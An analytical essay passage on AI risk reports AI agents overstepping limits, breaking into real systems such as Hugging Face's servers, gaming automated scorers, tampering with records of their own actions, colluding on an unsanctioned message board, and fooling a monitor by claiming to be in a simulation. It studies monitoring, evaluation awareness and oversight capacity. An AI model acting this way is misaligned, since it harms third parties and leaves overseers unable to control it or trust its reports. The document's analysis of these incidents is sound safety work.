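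Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz calls it a theory of "operational excellence", in which good work and moderate caution bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He thinks Amodei has to believe it, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to set an example for its rivals.

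This criticism is fair, because the passage lists factors that the risk depends on without showing that it depends on them. Amodei could still be right, and the incidents of 2026 are some evidence that he is. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. He doubts that the same approach will be enough for superintelligence.

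### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but over the next five days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers.

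Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced the attack to unsolvable exercises that OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents given these exercises began looking for ways to cheat and soon found one that produced the right answers, but they wrongly predicted in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

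The agents sought access to outside systems as a means to a passing score, as instrumental convergence would predict. But many of them also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is strange for systems that supposedly protect their own goals above all. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but took part to help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the aim was always to fool the scorer, not people.

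Nobody asked for any of this, so it reflects something about the models. The investigators describe one of them, an unreleased model, as "highly persistent". But the attack also needed impossible tasks and a failure of isolation, and OpenAI could have prevented both. We can't tell from the investigation how common the tendency was, because it covered only agents that used the message board. Some of the tens of thousands of other agents may have found the board and ignored it, and some may never have found it.

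### Anthropic's four incidents

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, all built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, as is standard in these tests.

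The four models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository used by programmers around the world. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real.
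- An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had almost the same name as the fictional target.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to break into someone else's machine.

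Anthropic identified two faults. One was *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The other was *biased reasoning*, reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. For example, a separate copy of the research model looked at the evidence one piece at a time and judged that 66 percent of it pointed to the real internet. During the exercise, the model had read only 31 percent that way. In July, Anthropic had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

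Opus 4.7 was much less likely to access the real company's systems when clearly told not to. When Anthropic replayed parts of its run, the model went on to access them about 69 percent of the time. This fell to 23 percent when one of the systems displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator sent a message forbidding it. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. With stronger hints that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

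Better oversight would also have helped. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its publicly available Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But a separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50 percent when Anthropic hid that reasoning from it. A flaw in the model can therefore weaken the system meant to catch it.

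The configuration error can't explain everything, because Mythos 5 also misbehaved when testers had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The most severe case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), involved using fake accounts to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but it caused no real-world harm.

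Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models. Similar results across companies are one thing we'd expect if the danger were intrinsic. However, the leading companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so the shared fault could come from those methods rather than from advanced AI as such.

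### How much training changes the rates

The claim that AI is intrinsically catastrophic also suggests that bad tendencies should get worse as models become more capable. Anthropic tested eight of its models in simulated versions of the incidents. One was a security exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Other tasks were ordinary software work that a model could not finish without testing or breaking the boundary of its *sandbox*, the closed-off environment it runs in.

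| Model, roughly from older to newer | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of the eight, but it was far from the worst on either test. A different model was worst on each test, so a model can behave recklessly in one setting and fairly well in another. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and that the tests may not rank the models precisely. Still, the gap between Mythos 5 and its successor on the first test is much too large to be due to chance.

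These models differ in capability as well as training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. Two other comparisons come closer to isolating it. One used a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, in which none of the eight models attacked. But Anthropic had also trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to *reward hack*, meaning to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and this variant attacked in 38 percent of runs.

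The second comparison is between two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained. The first version's training included some impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure and stopping. The second version, trained without these tasks, did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation. Employees also found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers that decision a mistake.

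In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic took a partly trained Mythos 5 and continued its training with a larger set of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. The test had only 12 scenarios, and another AI model did the scoring, but the two versions started from the same point and ended up noticeably different.

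This supports Amodei's claim that developers' choices matter, although here his own company made the wrong one. It also shows a weakness in his argument, because a developer can hold a model back only if something looks wrong, and the tests at the time gave Anthropic little reason to worry. Anthropic can make the biased reasoning less common, but it still hasn't found a single root cause and doesn't fully understand where the problem comes from.

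Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company found the model less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. METR (2026) also judged it substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards. More capable models therefore do not necessarily behave worse on these sandbox tests, at least at present levels of capability.

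### Models that suspect a test

The main reason to doubt these results is that newer models often suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during safety audits. In 43 percent of transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

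Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90 percent of scenarios and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaved in half of the others, testers would measure an overall misbehaviour rate of only 5 percent. In real work that raised no suspicion, the rate could be 50 percent. This example is invented and extreme, but a low overall rate in tests can't by itself rule out a similar gap in a real model.

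Suspecting that a situation is fake can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, every run with a severely harmful action included reasoning that the situation was fake in some way. A model has a reason to be careful if it suspects it is being checked, but it may conclude that it can't hurt anyone if it thinks nothing around it is real. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

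Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 did real damage while describing the real internet as simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects it is being tested, because the model might behave differently without that suspicion.

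Evidence from outside these tests is mildly reassuring. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception by Mythos 5.1. But it also reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. The same model had never tried to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's simulated software tasks, so a score of zero on one test does not mean that the behaviour has disappeared.

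### Whether the models went "rogue"

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, denies that the Hugging Face attack was a case of rogue AI. Archer and Suhendra think the usual fear, of a machine with very general intelligence that follows a harmless request to a ruinous conclusion, contradicts itself, because a generally intelligent machine would notice when a plan had stopped making sense and question it. In their view, language models are "plot extenders", which continue whatever story they find themselves in and can't step outside it. They conclude that the incidents show the limits of AI's generality, and that giving a model tools or a body doesn't by itself remove those limits.

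A model in a hacking exercise kept treating new systems as part of the exercise, even when they belonged to strangers. One possible reason, Anthropic suggests, is that many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one.

But the models sometimes questioned the plan. The research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company, although it did so in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point. When Anthropic added an explicit option to abandon the task without penalty, the model took it every time after finding that its original target was down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical, so a failure to notice does not fully explain their behaviour.

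Whether "rogue" is the right word also matters less than it might seem, because Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether the agents wanted something or were only continuing a story. If Archer and Suhendra are right that language models can't question their own plans, the fault is inherent in language models, which is closer to the claim that AI is intrinsically catastrophic than their title suggests. Training would then make the fault less common without removing it, which is also consistent with Anthropic's results.

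### What this can show about much stronger systems

These results are strong evidence against one simple version of the intrinsic claim, that a given level of capability produces the same dangerous behaviour however developers train the model. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Also, none of these tests gave a model a real chance to take control, which is the situation that worries MIRI most.

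A lower rate of bad behaviour doesn't necessarily mean less danger. If a new model failed a tenth as often as the old one, but each failure did ten times as much damage or people ran ten times as many agents in similar conditions, the expected harm would be the same. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks a group of more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. For a system capable of taking permanent control, even one failure in a thousand attempts would be far too many.

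Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in its newest model is low. It is unclear how far findings about such models extend to more capable ones. Amodei argues that slowing down to study alignment made little sense in 2023, because it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal. But they could reveal just as little about superintelligence, if it differs from them as much as they differ from the models of 2023.

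The evidence would be more persuasive if rates kept falling through several large increases in capability, at more than one company, in tests that models couldn't distinguish from real work. So far, many improvements have come after something went wrong. Anthropic added tests for impossible security exercises only after its models had attacked real systems during such exercises. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Anthropic believes current methods can probably fix the specific faults behind its own incidents, but says making extremely powerful future models reliably safe is an unsolved technical problem.

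## How AI can add social complexity faster than institutions can oversee it

AI could add social complexity faster than institutions can oversee it even if every model behaved as its developers intended. Agents that follow instructions still write code, place orders and submit applications, and people still have to notice when the results go wrong. If the amount of checking needed grows faster than people's capacity to do it, more errors will get through and last longer. This reasoning comes from studies of control, accidents and failing societies, most of them older than modern AI.

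### How much a regulator can control

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the most exact version in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described regulation as a game played on a table of letters. A disturbance determines the row. The regulator, which could be a thermostat, a doctor or a government ministry, then selects a column based on that row, and the outcome is the letter where the two cross. Ashby wanted to know how far a regulator can reduce the number of different outcomes.

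His answer requires that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always gave the same response would get a different outcome for every disturbance. Suppose there are 64 possible disturbances and the regulator has 8 responses. Each response leads to a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so the 8 responses together can lead to it for at most 8. Even with the best choice of responses, the regulator therefore gets at least 64/8 = 8 different outcomes across the 64 disturbances. It would need at least 64 responses to get the same outcome every time.

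Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. If we measure variety in bits, so that each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, the law becomes

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

and the example gives 6 − 3 = 3 bits, or 8 outcomes.

The law is a fact about the ways a table can be filled in, so no invention could refute it. But its condition often fails in practice, because the surroundings absorb many disturbances without a regulator's help. A tortoise's shell, for example, makes many different blows equally harmless. If the same outcome can appear up to four times in a column, the minimum in the example falls from 8 outcomes to 2. In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001), Heylighen and Joslyn therefore reject the popular version of the law, that a controller always needs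 at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. They point out that a bacterium can only change how often it moves randomly, yet this is usually enough to find food and escape poisons. Backups, deposit insurance and spending limits absorb disturbances in society in a similar way. With a spending limit, for example, many different mistakes by a purchasing agent lead to the same small loss.

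Eight outcomes may also be fine if all eight are tolerable, because Ashby counted regulation as successful when it kept the outcome within an acceptable range. His law therefore sets a limit on control but does not imply disaster.

He added that regulators can't control more than they can take in. One of his exercises describes a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the enemy's variety. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. People who oversee AI face both limits. An agency could read every incident report and still have little control if it can only approve or ban a system.

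Regulation can be useful without preventing every error. A thermostat, for example, responds to errors only after they happen. Ashby noted that this kind of regulation works well when harm comes in degrees. A thirsty animal feels discomfort long before it dies, so it looks for water. Recalls and accident investigations similarly use small failures to prevent large ones. In these terms, MIRI's worry about superintelligence is that people won't learn enough from small failures before the first fatal one.

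Ashby also thought that the variety of disturbances usually causes more difficulty than size. A million identical agents doing one simple job could be easier to oversee than a hundred agents that improvise. When a system has more variety than its regulator can handle, he advised choosing what to control. For example, an ecologist might concentrate on viral infections and leave bacterial ones alone.

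### Why overload can come suddenly

Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 16 agents can form 120 pairs and 256 agents can form 32,640. The larger group has 16 times as many agents and 272 times as many pairs through which an error or a stolen password could pass. The number of possible groups of three or more agents grows even faster.

These are only possible connections, and most organisations work hard to prevent most of them. If 255 agents deal only with one coordinator, the group of 256 has 255 links. How many of the possible connections form depends on the design and on whether it works in practice. OpenAI meant its agents to have no contact with one another during the hacking test in July 2026, but about 1,200 of them used a shared message board, which made about 719,400 pairs possible.

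Steady growth in workload can overwhelm reviewers abruptly. For example, an office working around the clock might be able to review 100 cases a day. Cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average number of days from a case's arrival to its completion is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured in cases per day.

| Arrivals per day | Average time to completion | Average number of cases in the office |
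|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 minutes | 1 |
| 90 | 2.4 hours | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | No stable average | Grows by about 10 a day |

Going from 90 arrivals a day to 99 adds only 10 percent to the work but makes the average case take ten times as long. At 50 arrivals, the office has plenty of idle time to recover from a busy hour. At 99 it has almost none, so one bad morning can cause delays for weeks. At 110 it never catches up, and after a year it is about 3,650 cases behind, more than five weeks' work.

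In the model, reviewers take every case and never hurry. Real reviewers can put the most important cases first or skim. Skimming keeps the queue short but lets more errors through, so a regulator may be badly overloaded even though its waiting times look fine. Extra capacity can end an overload as abruptly as it began. If the office could review 200 cases a day and 110 arrived, each would take an average of 16 minutes.

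The same model shows why growth rates matter. Suppose the office starts with 50 arrivals a day and a capacity of 100. If arrivals grow by 5 percent a month and capacity by 1 percent, arrivals will overtake capacity in about 18 months. If the growth in arrivals slows to 2 percent, this will take almost six years. It will never happen if arrivals grow no faster than capacity. Slower growth therefore gives the office more time, but arrivals will still overtake capacity unless the office uses that time to expand faster or the growth in arrivals slows further.

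### Accidents, collapse and ingenuity

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have a serious accident sooner or later, even if they have enough inspectors and however hard people try to prevent it. In these systems, parts interact in ways that operators don't expect or can't see, and one event quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to step in. Perrow called the second property *tight coupling*.

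Perrow's best-known case is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Perrow thought such systems are hard to manage because handling unexpected interactions requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, which conflicts with the strict central control that tight coupling requires.

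Critics of Perrow's theory answer that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems and rarely have disasters. Researchers at Berkeley studied two examples, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where staff train constantly, have backups for important equipment and people, and report small mistakes before they grow. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody has an agreed measure of coupling and it is easy to call a system tightly coupled after it has failed. These are good reasons to doubt that accidents are inevitable. But carrier crews built up their habits over decades, with equipment that changed fairly slowly. Companies now replace frontier AI models every few months, so users have much less time to learn how each one fails.

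In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that the cost of oversight can itself weaken a society. Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and rules, which all have to be paid for. The first additions tend to solve the easiest problems, while later ones cost more and achieve less. Eventually a society may spend so much on running itself that it has too few reserves to survive a shock it would once have withstood. Tainter's examples include the Western Roman Empire, whose later emperors paid for a larger army and bureaucracy with heavier taxes and debased coins, until many of their subjects gained little from the empire's survival.

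A society's complexity and what it gets in return are difficult to measure, so diminishing returns are much easier to see after a collapse than before one. New technology or a new source of energy can raise the returns again, as Tainter accepted. AI might do this by making administration cheaper. It could also lead to much more administration if companies used AI to write longer applications and their opponents used it to write longer objections.

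Paz (2025) makes a related complaint in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* about laws that sort AI systems into risk classes. Companies can respond by splitting up a product, renaming it or passing the risk on to their customers, so paperwork increases while the harm moves somewhere regulators aren't looking. This probably happens to some extent, but Paz offers no data and doesn't show that the displaced harm is as large as the harm these laws prevent. He wants regulators to treat each rule as an experiment, simulate its effects beforehand and keep revising it. That would require even more oversight capacity, which is already scarce.

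The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon described the general problem in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000). A society has an ingenuity gap when it needs ideas for solving practical problems faster than it can produce and apply them. These include social problems, such as how to design a fair institution. Homer-Dixon worried especially about social ingenuity, because reforms are slow and people with something to lose will oppose them.

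An economic objection is that a shortage of solutions makes them more valuable, so people produce more of them. AI strengthens this objection, because models that can prove famous theorems are a large new source of technical ingenuity. They help less with problems that require people to agree. A model could quickly draft many workable treaties, but governments would still have to negotiate one, ratify it and trust one another to keep it. AI could therefore worsen the shortage of political solutions even as it eases the shortage of technical ones.

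### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies similar ideas to catastrophe. Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe what she calls a *decisive* risk, such as a superintelligence that suddenly takes over. An *accumulative* risk builds through smaller harms that weaken institutions until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. The harms spread between connected systems and make each other worse. Distrust of the news, for example, makes it harder for a government to calm a financial panic.

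Her main example is an imaginary world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, faster than workers could retrain. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes official announcements. Countries too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into larger wars.

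This catastrophe falls under the pace claim, since much of the damage comes from companies introducing AI faster than workers and governments can adjust. Each step is believable, but the whole sequence could still be very unlikely, and Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities. She accepts that researchers still have to test the model against historical data, and that nobody yet knows which warning signs would show a collapse was near.

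Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that today's world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but it doesn't show that people couldn't recover. The pandemic killed millions of people, yet the same connections helped scientists share the virus's genome within weeks and develop vaccines within a year. Because connection can speed up recovery as well as damage, Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on the damage continuing to outpace the recovery.

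*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a blackout or crash. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of their income and, with it, their influence as consumers. Strikes would no longer be effective, and a state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

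In this scenario, managers hand over decisions because a company that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't, and no AI system has to seize power. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Automation also speeds up when people expect it, because fewer of them will spend years learning a skill that a machine may soon have. Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice and stop this. They answer that companies could protect their growing profits by using them to influence politics and public opinion.

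In the milder version, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while their share of economic power shrinks towards zero. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Only the harsher version involves mass death, but humans could permanently lose control in both.

Kulveit and colleagues mention in "Gradual Disempowerment" that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, but most of their argument would apply equally if it developed slowly. Workers lose as much bargaining power if machines replace them over sixty years as they do over six. Slower change would give people more time to find new sources of influence, such as shared ownership of AI companies or stronger constitutional rights, but they would have to use that time. In this respect the argument is closer to the claim that AI is intrinsically catastrophic than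 the paper's title suggests. However, it attributes the danger to people's dependence on wages for power, which politics can change, rather than to an AI system's goals.

Countries with a lot of oil offer a rough comparison, because their governments can also raise money without relying much on their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia gets most of its revenue from oil and gives its people very little say in government. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still depends on its workers for much of its tax revenue. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens, but nobody has seen whether they would survive if it hardly depended on them at all.

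In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts describe a society that slides into disaster without serious opposition. They include feedback that makes harms worse but leave out strikes, protests, new laws and changes of mind. Following the historian Alex Roland, he compares technology to an open door, because inventing something doesn't force anyone to use it. In 2026, AI company employees and executives appealed for slower development, which is some evidence for his view.

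The charge is a little too strong, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and does include opposition, though in her example citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Jedlička doesn't show that opposition would succeed, and he expects it to bring dangers of its own. He thinks people who expect superhuman AI might cause a major upheaval before anybody builds it, much as enough frightened customers can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money. He calls this a *social singularity*. If he is right, change is less likely to be gradual, but it won't necessarily be safer.

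### An amplifier, or one more institution

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) trace the danger to existing conflicts. Human writing contains threats and exploitation as well as cooperation, so a model that learns from it can reproduce either. Further training makes coercive behaviour less common, but they doubt that it can remove the underlying patterns. They also doubt that anyone could align AI with "humanity's interests", since people disagree about what those are. They worry most about AI speeding up the pursuit of incompatible aims.

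Societies have survived such conflicts partly because of *friction*, the delays and barriers that stop a bad decision from taking effect everywhere at once. Sornette and colleagues think advanced AI would remove much of this friction. They cite the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading sent US share prices plunging within minutes, and a Soviet warning system that falsely reported American missiles in 1983.

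Both examples support the argument, but they also show that a little friction can be enough. The main futures market in the Flash Crash steadied after a safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and share prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. In 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. Sornette and colleagues therefore recommend keeping useful friction, such as a mandatory delay before any AI-driven decision with irreversible effects.

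They also concede that more powerful tools don't always cause instability. If everyone gets the same help with a simple, familiar task, the weaker competitors may catch up. They don't expect this in politics and business, where a few organisations tend to find new uses for a technology first and pull ahead. They leave open whether societies will adapt or collapse, so they predict strain rather than catastrophe.

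*AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, compares AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy. It builds on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article they wrote with two colleagues. In their view, the great upheaval people expect from AI began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and AI is its latest stage.

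Markets and bureaucracies help people cope with complexity by simplifying it. A price summarises information about supply and demand in one number. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders introduced standard grades so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect every load. But the owners of grain elevators learned to mix good grain with bad so that the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. Every simplification leaves out information, and somebody may profit from the omission. Farrell and Shalizi describe a language model as a simplified summary of an enormous body of text.

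AI can help with oversight, but only in part. A model can summarise a million public comments on a proposed regulation, which no office could read by hand. However, it is better at finding common themes than at recognising the one comment that describes a problem nobody had thought of, even though the regulator may need that comment most. Officials also have to choose between goals with no common measure, as the US War Production Board did when it weighed the needs of the army against those of civilians, and faster computers don't settle such choices. AI can therefore speed up some parts of government a great deal, but the parts that depend on political agreement may hold up the rest.

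The comparison with markets and libraries is less convincing for agents. Farrell and Shalizi reject the idea that large models are becoming agents with their own motives. Two months after their essay appeared, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had requested. It is debatable whether those agents had motives of their own, but they acted in a way that a library can't. Markets also produce results that nobody intended, but laws and customs have had centuries to adjust to them.

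### Whether the mechanism needs AI

Any technology that multiplies actions faster than people can check them will create the same difficulty. Ashby's law applies even to thermostats, and Perrow wrote about reactors and Tainter about empires. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks created securities so complicated that neither their buyers nor regulators understood the risks.

AI is unusually likely to add complexity faster than institutions can oversee it, for two reasons. Companies can copy AI agents in minutes, so the number of actions that need checking can grow much faster than any government could hire and train inspectors. AI also replaces some people who provided informal oversight. A loan clerk may notice that an application looks odd and mention it to a colleague. If an agent takes over the clerk's job, the bank loses that check unless it builds a new one.

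But AI can also do the checking. If reviewing agents are as easy to copy as the agents they review, review capacity might keep up with arrivals, however fast arrivals grow. This is the best reply to the pace claim, and the queue model supports it as long as the reviewers are reliable.

The reply is weakest on variety, which overseers need under Ashby's law. A thousand copies of one reviewing model can read a thousand times as many cases, but they will tend to make the same mistakes, so they add much less variety than capacity. A monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation flagged very few of Mythos 5's harmful actions, and more copies of that monitor would probably not have helped much. Reviewers from different developers, with different training and access to different evidence, would be more useful. Someone would still have to decide what to do about the problems they find,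 and if people make those decisions, cases may queue there instead.

### Catastrophe or disorder

This mechanism mostly produces disorder, such as backlogs, fraud, market crashes and regulations that no longer fit what they regulate. These shocks can ruin lives without coming close to causing human extinction. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, from Farrell's newsletter, notes that they seem like "irrelevant froth" to people who expect AI to threaten human survival within decades, but seem extremely important to people who don't.

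Disorder can also kill millions of people. Farrell and Shalizi mention the famine in Maoist China, when provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central government took crops that people needed to eat, and more than 30 million starved. The famine did not involve AI, but it shows how dangerous a government can be when it acts forcefully on bad information. Its main cause was political rather than a shortage of inspectors, because local officials had strong reasons to exaggerate. It was a catastrophe in the sense of mass death, but it left most of humanity unharmed, and China eventually recovered.

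Overload would cause extinction or a permanent loss of control only if something prevented recovery. Kasirzadeh argues that many systems could fail together, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose the economic and political power they would need to reverse course. Neither is impossible, but societies have recovered from severe failures many times, and nobody has yet experienced the complete loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The evidence therefore suggests that extinction or permanent loss of control is a serious possibility, but not that it is likely.

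Overload could also keep reviewers from noticing a different danger, such as an engineered virus or an AI system capable of taking control. Suppose reviewers recognise every dangerous case they read but can read only 100 a day. If 110 cases arrive each day and they choose among them at random, they will miss one dangerous case in eleven. If 1,000 arrive, they will miss nine in ten, even though they are just as skilled and each case is no more dangerous than before.

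## How large the gap between AI and its oversight is today

Applying the queue model to society requires knowing how much checking AI makes necessary and how much people and institutions can do, and nobody has measured either. The nearest figures come from AI companies, which have started to report how much of their own research AI does and how they supervise it.

### How much AI research AI does

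Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its headline figure from a securities filing. According to the filing, the code contributed per engineer per day was also over 45 times the 2024 level. In January 2025, AI wrote only a few percent of the company's approved code, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

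Code is easy to count, but it is only part of research and development (R&D). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers R&D more broadly and reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, on which AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

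The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic got these numbers. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did, so Claude was grading its own contribution. The scale also has only a few steps, so a modest change in working habits could move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads". The increase is probably real, but AI's contribution may not have grown 26-fold.

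Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 90 percent because the two companies counted different things. If an engineer tells a model what to fix and corrects its first attempt, the model may have written nearly all the code, but the change still needed a person.

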